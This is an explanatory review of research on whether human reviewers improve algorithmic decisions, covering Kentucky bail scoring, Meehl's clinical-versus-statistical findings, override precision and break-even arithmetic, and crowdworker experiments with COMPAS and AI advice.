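# Do Human Reviewers Catch Algorithmic Errors? The Evidence from Courts, Hiring, Lending, Medicine and Public Services

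## What a human reviewer is expected to add

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a scoring tool assesses a case and a person then makes the final decision. Courts use it to decide who waits for trial in jail, banks to decide on loans, employers to choose among applicants, and hospitals to diagnose patients. Institutions that adopt it usually expect the person to catch the tool's mistakes. Psychologists began testing a version of that expectation in the mid-twentieth century, and economists, computer scientists and legal scholars have since studied it too.

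A bail case shows how the arrangement works. In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on charges that included possession of cocaine and a gun offence. Under state rules, according to the Kentucky Department of Pretrial Services, a pretrial specialist interviews and assesses an arrested person within 24 hours. Unless the person qualifies for immediate release, the specialist presents the findings to a judge, who decides after receiving a risk assessment, a recommendation, the police citation and the defendant's record. Judge Megan Thornton set White's bail at $7,500. He could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). He had not been convicted when Musgrave and Desrochers (2019) wrote about him the following June in *Justice by geography*.

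The algorithm in such a case can be very simple. Here the word means any tool that turns recorded facts about a case into a score or a recommendation, from a points table to a large language model. McKay reproduces a table of twelve yes-or-no questions that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, some years before White's arrest. A defendant got 7 points for facing a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for a past failure to appear in court, 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and 1 for having no verified means of support. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so a defendant with only these five factors scored 14 and was rated high risk. Judges saw only the category.

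A score is a prediction, and a recommendation adds a suggested action. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it gave no advice about high-risk defendants. According to McKay, the economist Alex Albright found that the recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the scoring stayed the same.

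The judge is the reviewer, the person who sees the algorithm's output and makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. If a tool gives only a score, someone has to set a cut-off before any decision can count as an override. McKay does not report White's risk level, so the decision on his bail may or may not have been an override.

### Four possible results

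Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing a defendant. If he would skip his hearing, the recommendation is wrong. A judge who detains him corrects the error, which is a corrective override, and a judge who releases him leaves it uncorrected. If he would attend, the recommendation is right, so releasing him is the right decision and detaining him is a mistaken override. The same results arise, with the decisions swapped, when the algorithm recommends detention.

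| | Reviewer changes the output | Reviewer keeps the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output was wrong** | Corrective override | Error goes through |
| **Output was right** | Mistaken override | Right decision stands |

Human review improves on the algorithm only if the corrective overrides outweigh the mistaken ones, and reviewers can't easily tell whether they do. A judge may hear that a defendant she released missed court, but she never learns whether one she jailed would have appeared. McKay points out that lenders have the same problem, since nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and that this one-sided feedback may make decision-makers harsher.

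Some of an algorithm's errors are due to chance, and even a perfect reviewer would miss some of these. If one in ten low-risk defendants misses court, an algorithm that recommends release for all of them will be wrong about that one, and there may be nothing in the file or the courtroom to tell him apart from the other nine. Reviewers also override algorithms for reasons unrelated to prediction, so not every override is an attempt to correct an error. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) distinguishes judges who think the risk estimate for a defendant is wrong from judges who accept the estimate but want to release more people, or fewer, at every level of risk.

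### The case for a human check

Angelova and colleagues describe the hope that a human reviewer will add information the algorithm lacks and correct its inaccurate predictions. Supporters of human review usually point to private information, unusual cases and changed conditions.

Private information means facts about a case that the reviewer can see and the algorithm cannot. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, gives the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. Neither appears among Kentucky's twelve questions. A judge might also learn at the hearing that a defendant has just got a place in a drug treatment programme, while the table still adds 2 points for a history of drug abuse. But a fact that only the judge can see is not necessarily useful. Remorse helps her only if remorseful defendants behave differently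 on release and she can tell real remorse from feigned remorse.

The argument that people can catch unusual cases a formula misses is older than the computer tools. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to reasoning from groups to individuals. He held that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent among them has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the argument its best-known form in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, although the formula may be excellent, because broken legs are too rare to be included in it. The example is persuasive because the broken leg is beyond dispute and nearly settles the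 matter by itself. A nervous manner or an odd gap in a work history has neither property, and a reviewer who treats such things as equally decisive will override the formula far too often.

Conditions also change after a tool's designers have fixed its weights. If a court starts sending defendants text reminders and missed hearings fall sharply, the tool still adds the same 2 points for an old failure to appear until somebody revises it. A judge who sits every day may notice within months that more defendants are turning up.

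### The case against

A hearing can also add noise to judges' decisions, meaning variation that has nothing to do with the outcome they are supposed to predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name demeanour and fatigue among the sources of noise. A judge who is tired after a long afternoon, for example, might detain a man she would have released that morning. It is also noise when two equally strict judges would jail different people from the same list for reasons unrelated to risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme variation among judges who received their cases at random. A points table at least gives the same score for the same answers, and a reviewer can lose that consistency without being biased in any direction.

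Bias is a systematic tilt for or against a kind of person or case that the facts do not justify, so averaging over many decisions does not remove it as it would noise. A judge who treats every defendant with an out-of-state address as likely to flee is biased if such people in fact come to court about as often as anyone else. Racial bias is a more familiar concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. Algorithms can also be biased, because the arrest records behind them reflect where and whom the police chose to arrest. A reviewer may therefore remove a bias or reintroduce one.

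Automation bias means accepting an automated output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. The Kentucky defendant with 14 points got half of them from a pending case. Suppose a court dismissed that case yesterday and the judge has the dismissal in the case papers. The defendant's correct score is then 7, well inside the moderate band. A judge who sees "high risk" and sets bail accordingly without looking further shows automation bias. If nobody had been told of the dismissal, the decision would be just as wrong, but because of faulty records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance in the court studies they review, though they call for more research that follows judges over time.

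The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's output even where it is the better guide. For example, a judge might release a defendant scored as low-risk who then commits a violent crime, and for the next year she might discount every low score, although the scores are as accurate as before. Professional pride can have the same effect. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock reproduces Meehl's 1986 list of reasons why his fellow psychologists still resisted formulas, which include fear for one's job, damage to one's self-image as an expert, and a feeling that it is dehumanising to forecast a person's conduct with an equation.

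Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct ones, so a remedy for one can easily worsen the other. Training staff to trust the tool will reduce mistaken overrides but may also reduce corrective ones. The number of overrides alone is therefore a poor measure of review quality, because a low number could mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that they are careful and the algorithm is very good.

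### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person: the clinical method, in which an expert weighs the facts mentally, and the statistical method, in which a formula or table combines them. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that had tried both, depending on how strictly one selected them. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the expert or better.

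One of the earliest comparisons of human and statistical prediction concerned parole in Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. According to figures Pollock quotes from Meehl, two prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count when they predicted success on parole (85 and 80 per cent correct, against 76) but less accurate when they predicted failure (30 and 51 per cent, against 69). The psychiatrists could also leave out doubtful cases, whereas the count covered every prisoner.

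Another of Meehl's examples helps explain why experts predict less accurately than formulas. Skilled readers of social casework files rated features of a client's first interview, and a crude index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another. They could evidently identify the relevant facts but went wrong in combining them.

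Decades of further studies gave much the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. They counted a study as favouring one or the other only if the gap in accuracy was about as large as 60 per cent correct against 50. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. The 8 had no subject or profession in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to experts' accuracy.

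This result counts against the argument from private information. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and in no study did the formula have more than the experts. The extra information seldom made the experts more accurate than the formula, though it may partly explain why the two performed equally well in so many studies. An institution therefore cannot justify a human check merely by pointing out that its staff have more information than the algorithm. Meehl noted that the early evidence could have missed a few clinicians who reliably beat the formula, because only five of his studies reported results for individual clinicians.

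Practitioners often answered that they used both formulas and judgment, so there was no need to argue over the two. Grove and Meehl accepted this for research, but replied that anyone making a prediction about a particular patient or prisoner must still combine the facts either by formula or by judgment. If a reviewer has the final say, the decision is made by judgment whenever the two disagree.

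### Three questions

Most of the clinical-versus-statistical studies compared an expert with a formula. They did not examine what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and can change it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the research on courts is scattered across disciplines with different terms and assumptions. They sort it by three questions: how accurately a tool predicts, how it compares with an unaided person, and what happens to decisions when a person receives its output as advice.

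Researchers can assess a tool's accuracy without involving a reviewer. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or be rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many errors for a reviewer to find. Whether such a tool beats an unaided judge is a separate question, and the answer can vary by tool and court.

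Neither answer settles whether a person with the final say improves on the algorithm. A tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions if they ignore it. A tool that predicts worse than judges might still be useful if it and the judges make errors on different cases, so that the two together beat either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. To test whether judges improve on the algorithm, researchers have to compare the judges' final decisions with what the algorithm would have decided by itself, as Angelova and colleagues do. Comparing judges who have the tool with judges who lack it shows only whether the tool helps the judges.

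One study in Meehl's book made both comparisons. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing them for most of an hour. Most counsellors were less accurate than a formula that used only an aptitude test and rank in high school. When they were shown the formula's prediction, the weaker counsellors became as accurate as the stronger ones. But the counsellors' forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the formula's own, so on balance their input made the predictions worse. The study is weak evidence about judges or doctors, because the counsellors were graduate students and the loss of accuracy was only borderline statistically significant.

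## How to score a reviewer's overrides

The counsellors in Meehl's book made the formula's forecasts worse on balance. They may have missed most of the formula's errors, or caught many but spoiled even more good forecasts. Three rates are needed to tell which happened.

The detection rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the reviewer changes. The rate of mistaken overrides is the share of its correct outputs that she changes. Override precision is the share of her overrides that correct an error. A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, if the algorithm makes many errors in a year and she overrides only one output, correctly, she has perfect precision but a detection rate close to zero.

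### A worked example

Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 150 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. A reviewer overrides 100 of its outputs. Forty overrides are corrective and 60 are mistaken, which leaves 850 + 40 − 60 = 830 right decisions and lowers accuracy to 83 per cent.

If the reviewer had picked 100 outputs to override at random, only about 15 would have been wrong, and accuracy would have dropped to 78 per cent. Her precision was 40 per cent, so she can tell wrong outputs from right ones much better than chance, but the decisions would still have been more accurate without her.

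Real reviewers can do worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw advice from GPT-5.1, a large language model. Three car experts had already decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants went against the advice in 30.5 per cent of cases.

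| Measure | Calculation | Invented reviewer | Car-price participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | corrective overrides ÷ wrong outputs | 27% | 39% |
| Rate of mistaken overrides | mistaken overrides ÷ right outputs | 7% | 28% |
| Override precision | corrective overrides ÷ all overrides | 40% | 32% |
| Precision of blind overriding | wrong outputs ÷ all outputs | 15% | 25% |
| Accuracy before review | right outputs ÷ all outputs | 85% | 75% |
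| Accuracy after review | right decisions ÷ all decisions | 83% | 64% |

The participants caught a larger share of the errors than the invented reviewer did, but they lost much more accuracy because they also rejected more than a quarter of the good advice. Their results are a poor guide to how professionals would do, because the researchers excluded car dealers and appraisers and paid everyone the same fee regardless of how well they judged.

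### When overriding pays

In a yes-or-no decision, changing a wrong output always produces the right answer. Each corrective override therefore adds one right decision and each mistaken override removes one, so review raises accuracy only if override precision is above one half. This condition holds however accurate the algorithm is. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues derive it formally in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025). When there are more than two options, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged, but corrective overrides must still outnumber mistaken ones for review to raise accuracy.

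Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, and few institutions would agree that they are. A false positive means acting when there was no need, such as ordering a follow-up scan for a healthy patient. A false negative means failing to act when there was a need, such as sending a patient with a tumour home. Call the cost of a false positive F, the cost of a false negative N, and the probability that the patient has a tumour p. Ordering the scan then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not ordering it has an expected cost of p × N. The scan is the cheaper choice when

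p > F ÷ (F + N).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

The break-even precision for overrides depends on the same costs and on the direction of the change. A doctor who adds a scan the algorithm did not recommend saves N when she is right and wastes F when she is wrong, so she needs a precision above F ÷ (F + N), which is 10 per cent here. A doctor who cancels a recommended scan saves F when she is right and loses N when she is wrong, so she needs a precision above N ÷ (F + N), or 90 per cent.

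Under this weighting, the value of the invented reviewer's 40 corrective and 60 mistaken overrides depends on their direction. If all of them added scans, she found 40 tumours and ordered 60 unnecessary scans, a net gain worth 300 scans. If all of them cancelled scans, she avoided 40 unnecessary scans and missed 60 tumours, a net loss worth 500 scans. Accuracy falls by two percentage points in both cases. An institution that considers one type of error worse than the other therefore has to score the two directions separately.

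Somebody also has to decide how much weight each type of error gets, and the reviewer may disagree with the decision. If a judge accepts the risk estimates but is more lenient than the official weights imply, many of her overrides will count as mistakes even though her predictions were not wrong. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid relying on a single set of weights. They fix the weight of a false negative at 1, vary the weight of a false positive, and work out at which ratios the data favour decisions made with the algorithm's advice, at which they favour decisions made without it, and at which they are inconclusive.

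### Why a better algorithm is harder to review

A hypothetical reviewer changes 60 per cent of an algorithm's wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its right ones. If the algorithm errs 15 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects, on average, 90 of the 150 wrong outputs and makes 42.5 of the 850 right ones wrong. Her overrides produce a net gain of 47.5 right decisions.

Now her employer buys an algorithm that errs 2 per cent of the time. She corrects 12 of the 20 wrong outputs and spoils 49 of the 980 right ones, a net loss of 37. She is as good as before at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but her override precision has dropped from 68 per cent to 20 per cent because there are few errors to correct and many more right outputs to spoil.

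If e is the algorithm's error rate, d the detection rate and m the rate of mistaken overrides, review changes accuracy by

d × e − m × (1 − e).

A reviewer leaves accuracy unchanged when e = m ÷ (d + m). For the reviewer above, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7 per cent, and she lowers accuracy if the algorithm errs less often than that. If its error rate were 2 per cent and she still caught 60 per cent of errors, she could turn no more than about 1.2 per cent of right outputs into wrong ones without lowering accuracy.

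Participants in experiments have had much higher break-even points. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people overrode 35.1 per cent of incorrect recommendations and followed 81.6 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, they could have improved an algorithm's results only if it was wrong more than about 34 per cent of the time. The figure for participants in the car-price experiment is about 42 per cent.

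Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a reviewer, however skilled, must lower accuracy if she overrides the algorithm more than twice as often as it errs. Even if she catches every error, her remaining overrides are all mistaken and outnumber the corrections. If the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time, for example, a reviewer who overrides more than 20 per cent of its outputs will be less accurate than the algorithm alone.

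The calculation for the new algorithm holds only if the reviewer keeps the same two rates, and she may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI systems and too little on weaker ones. A reviewer with a better algorithm might override less, which would protect right outputs but let more errors through. If the new algorithm has eliminated the obvious errors, the remaining ones may also be harder to spot. A reviewer's rates with an old algorithm are therefore an unreliable guide to how she will do with its replacement.

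### What an override rate leaves out

The hypothetical reviewer overrode 100 outputs, or 10 per cent of the total. If all 100 overrides had corrected errors, accuracy would have risen to 95 per cent, and if all had been mistaken, it would have fallen to 75 per cent. In a starker example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an algorithm is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow it 70 per cent of the time, so final accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent.

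A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is vigilant. A clerk who has to show that he is exercising judgment could reverse every tenth output without opening a file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about correction rates, and recommends that institutions also check the reasons for rejecting outputs, the time spent on reviews, and a selection of individual cases.

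A low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, since a reviewer may reach the algorithm's answer independently. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge making bail decisions saw a risk assessment tool's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge saw it, and 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge did not.

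Researchers can measure how people rely on an algorithm's advice by asking for their own answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these first answers to count how often people dropped a right answer for wrong advice and how often they dropped a wrong answer for right advice. When the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of this method, which are that people may stick to their first answer and that many workplaces never ask for one.

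Final accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise without reviewers catching more errors. In the car-price experiment, some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group was more accurate (66.9 per cent against 61.8) but overrode a smaller share of the wrong advice (35.4 per cent against 43.8). That drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra information made errors easier to spot. Accuracy rose because the second group followed more of the right advice, and the advice was usually right.

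Studies often call such failings over-reliance, when people accept wrong advice, or under-reliance, when they reject right advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that these labels can contradict each other. The invented reviewer would have been more accurate if she had accepted every output, which suggests under-reliance. But of her 170 wrong final decisions, 110 came from accepting wrong outputs and 60 from mistaken overrides, which suggests over-reliance.

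Guo and colleagues instead compare the reviewer with an ideal one who has the same information, and look only at cases where her own answer differs from the algorithm's. They divide her shortfall into the part that comes from siding with the algorithm too often or too seldom overall and the part that comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Telling a reviewer how accurate the algorithm is may correct her general level of trust, but to choose the right cases she may need clearer information or a stronger incentive to study each one.

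### The comparison a study needs

To judge a human check, a study must measure how well the person and the algorithm each do alone, and how well the person does with the algorithm. It needs all three measurements to test for complementarity, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines by comparing the three sets of errors. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any case in which final decisions are better than the algorithm's own. By that standard, a skilled person working with a poor algorithm could count as a success even if that person would have decided better alone.

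*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from one set of experiments that show what each comparison contributes. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

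If the hotel study had not measured the AI alone, the AI's advice would seem a clear success, since it raised people's accuracy by 14 points, and we would not know that the AI did better without them. If the study had not measured people alone, it would have shown that involving them lowered accuracy by four points, but not that the AI had helped them. The car-price experiment did not measure people alone, because every participant saw AI advice. Most of the clinical-versus-statistical research measured people and algorithms only separately. A study designed that way could not have predicted that people and the AI together would do better than either alone on birds, but worse than the AI alone on hotels.

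The result most often missing is how the algorithm does alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone. Across all 1,955, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, they did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the 2024 review of 106 earlier experiments, which all measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

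These averages combine cases with different results. In the 2024 review, people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The review suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review adds least accuracy where an institution has the strongest reason to use an algorithm. But where the law requires a person to decide, it may matter only whether the algorithm helps that person.

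The missing comparison has also affected advice about design. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that in earlier experiments, explanations made people working with AI more accurate only when the AI alone was more accurate than the two together.

Complementarity does occur. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who worked with a language model on stock decisions scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. Even when working separately, both had the output of a conventional optimisation program, so the person still had algorithmic help. Small studies can also find complementarity by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who overrides three of ten recommendations at random, when three are wrong, has an 18 per cent chance of beating the algorithm. Rating a single reviewer takes far more than ten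 cases.

A study can measure an algorithm alone without letting it make real decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what the tool recommended in every Dane County case, so they could compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. They could not see how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released without it, so they could only calculate a range for the difference between the tool's performance and the judge's. Even so, the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, and its advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

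## Experiments on whether ordinary people spot wrong risk predictions

Laboratory experiments avoid the missing outcomes that limited the Dane County trial. Researchers take old cases with a known outcome, such as those of defendants whom a court released, and ask people to predict the outcome without seeing it. They can then mark every answer right or wrong. Most participants are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

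### People and a risk tool without contact

The best-known of these experiments did not show participants an algorithm's predictions. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared crowdworkers with COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Four hundred crowdworkers each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. They predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and earned more for accurate predictions. On average they were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time.

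Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Part of that result depends on pooling, since 20 people judged each defendant and the crowd's answer was their majority vote, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, point out that people matched COMPAS only as a group and did slightly worse individually. A bail hearing usually has one judge, so the individual result is more relevant.

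The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, also objected. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it said the article credited the software with 137 inputs, most of which are not used to predict reoffending. That correction does not change the accuracy figures.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, raised a more serious objection. Dressel and Farid's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. The base rate, the share of people who have the predicted outcome, was also unusually close to half, with 48 per cent of the defendants rearrested. To test the effects of both features, Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 crowdworkers on four sets of cases. They gave feedback to randomly chosen participants and paid everyone for accuracy.

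On the original cases, participants were right 64 per cent of the time with feedback and 62 per cent without it. This small gap suggests that feedback explains little of the crowdworkers' success in 2018, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it was probably the cause. The even base rate probably mattered more. When participants had to predict rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11 per cent of defendants, they were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time.

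Always predicting "no rearrest" would also have been right 89 per cent of the time. Participants expected far too much crime, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Missing every violent reoffender would have produced only 11 errors in 100, so at least 29 of their 40 errors were false alarms.

For some cases, Lin and colleagues added ten facts about matters such as education, work and drug use. A statistical model ranked defendants more accurately with these facts, but people improved little or not at all. In one set of cases, the half of defendants whom participants rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to jail or prison. A random half would have included about 50 per cent, and the riskiest half according to an existing risk questionnaire included 74 per cent.

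Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, used Dressel and Farid's data to test whether human and COMPAS predictions complement each other. The crowdworkers and COMPAS disagreed about some defendants, but models that combined the two were not significantly better at predicting reoffending. However, the crowdworkers saw only a few recorded facts, so they could not contribute the private information that supporters of human review have in mind.

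### What people do with the prediction

In June 2018, Green and Chen recruited 554 crowdworkers. Each worker read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested before trial. A randomly selected group of workers also saw the estimates of an algorithm that used five facts about each defendant. The algorithm's AUC was 0.67, similar to that of tools used in American courts.

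The researchers scored each forecast as

1 − (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who missed court or was rearrested and 0 for one who did neither. A forecast of 30 per cent therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if he does not. Participants received $2 plus 8 cents multiplied by the score for each forecast.

People without advice scored 0.756 on average, people with the algorithm's advice scored 0.786, and the algorithm itself scored 0.807. Advice closed almost three-fifths of the gap between people and the algorithm, but people would have done better by copying the algorithm's forecasts. They changed its figure in 59 per cent of cases, and on balance the changes made the forecasts worse. Only 24 per cent of the people with advice beat the algorithm over their 25 cases, and some of those people must have been lucky.

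Some participants described how they had used the advice. The ten who said they followed it completely averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it averaged 0.77. Those who combined it with their own judgment averaged 0.79, whether they started from the algorithm's figure or their own. The first two groups are tiny, but this order is what one would expect if personal adjustments contained more noise than useful information.

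People may also respond little to advice. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. They were less resistant to advice than this suggests, because a person whose first answer already matches the advice has no reason to change it. People may also stick to an answer once they have given it, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned. Unaided people do not seem to be very accurate. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) reports that its 20 participants were right about reoffending 62.4 per cent of the time, and cites a figure of 60.2 per cent from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

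In March 2019 Green and Chen ran a larger experiment, which they describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

The study covered 1,156 crowdworkers who forecast pretrial behaviour and 732 who forecast whether borrowers would default on a loan. The algorithms had AUCs of 0.66 for pretrial behaviour and 0.71 for loan default. Each participant assessed 40 cases for $2 and a bonus of up to $2, either without advice or with advice in one of five formats. Advice improved forecasts in both settings in every format except the one that also showed participants the outcome after each case.

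In the pretrial setting, participants averaged 0.768 across all formats, including the one without advice, and the algorithm averaged 0.803. A person who answered "30 per cent" every time would have averaged about 0.78, because 32.3 per cent of the defendants in the sample missed court or were rearrested.

Oddly, feedback removed the benefit of advice, although feedback had helped the unaided participants in Lin and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that good forecasts often look wrong in individual cases. If an algorithm correctly gives ten defendants a 30 per cent risk, about three of them will get into trouble, and a participant who sees this may stop trusting the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to rely on it too little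 later.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge ten written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. Half the accounts contained lies. Participants saw each account with a rating from a supposed AI lie detector, from −50 for a confident "lie" to +50 for a confident "true", and then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers had invented the detector and made its verdicts right 89 per cent of the time for one group and 54 per cent for the other. They told each group how accurate its detector was.

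The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90 for telling true accounts from false ones, but people who saw its ratings reached only 0.76. The weak detector had an AUC of 0.54, and people who saw its ratings reached 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the accurate detector helped. However, Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which unaided people performed at about chance level, which suggests that the accurate detector helped considerably.

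Participants moved further from the detector's rating when it was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie. The scale produces some of this pattern, because someone who disagrees with a rating of −48 has almost no room to move down. But when the researchers measured the size of the changes regardless of direction, the changes grew with the detector's confidence only when it predicted a lie. Participants may have been reluctant to call someone a liar based on a machine's prediction.

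Human changes reduced accuracy even more in a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues also describe. An algorithm alone identified lies and truths correctly 69 per cent of the time. When people could overrule it or adjust its verdicts within limits, accuracy fell to about chance.

| Experiment | Measure | Bonus for accuracy | People alone | People with advice | Algorithm alone |
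|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | Correct answers | Yes | 62% | Not tested | 65% |
| Lin and colleagues, violent rearrest, no feedback | Correct answers | Yes | 60% | Not tested | 89% |
| Green and Chen, June 2018 | Average score | Yes | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Loconte and colleagues, accurate detector | AUC | No | Not tested | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Loconte and colleagues, weak detector | AUC | No | Not tested | 0.57 | 0.54 |

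### Knowing when to trust oneself

Reviewers have to judge whether they or the algorithm are more likely to be right about a case, and participants in the June 2018 experiment were poor at this. The more confident they were in their forecasts, the lower they tended to score. The algorithm's average score on a participant's 25 cases ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, depending on which defendants the participant was given, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done.

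People who never learn the outcomes have little basis for judging accuracy, but in the March 2019 experiment even participants who learned every outcome could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's well. Participants did not rely on the algorithm more where it performed better, whichever format they used. In 2018, participants could tell roughly how strongly the algorithm's advice had influenced them, but not whether they should have relied on it that much.

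People told how accurate an algorithm is may still rate themselves above it. Loconte and colleagues kept only participants who could recall the detector's accuracy. Participants rated themselves against the detector on a scale from 1 (the detector was better) to 10 (they were better). Those given the detector with 89 per cent accuracy averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Across both groups, people who rated themselves higher also moved further from the detector's verdicts.

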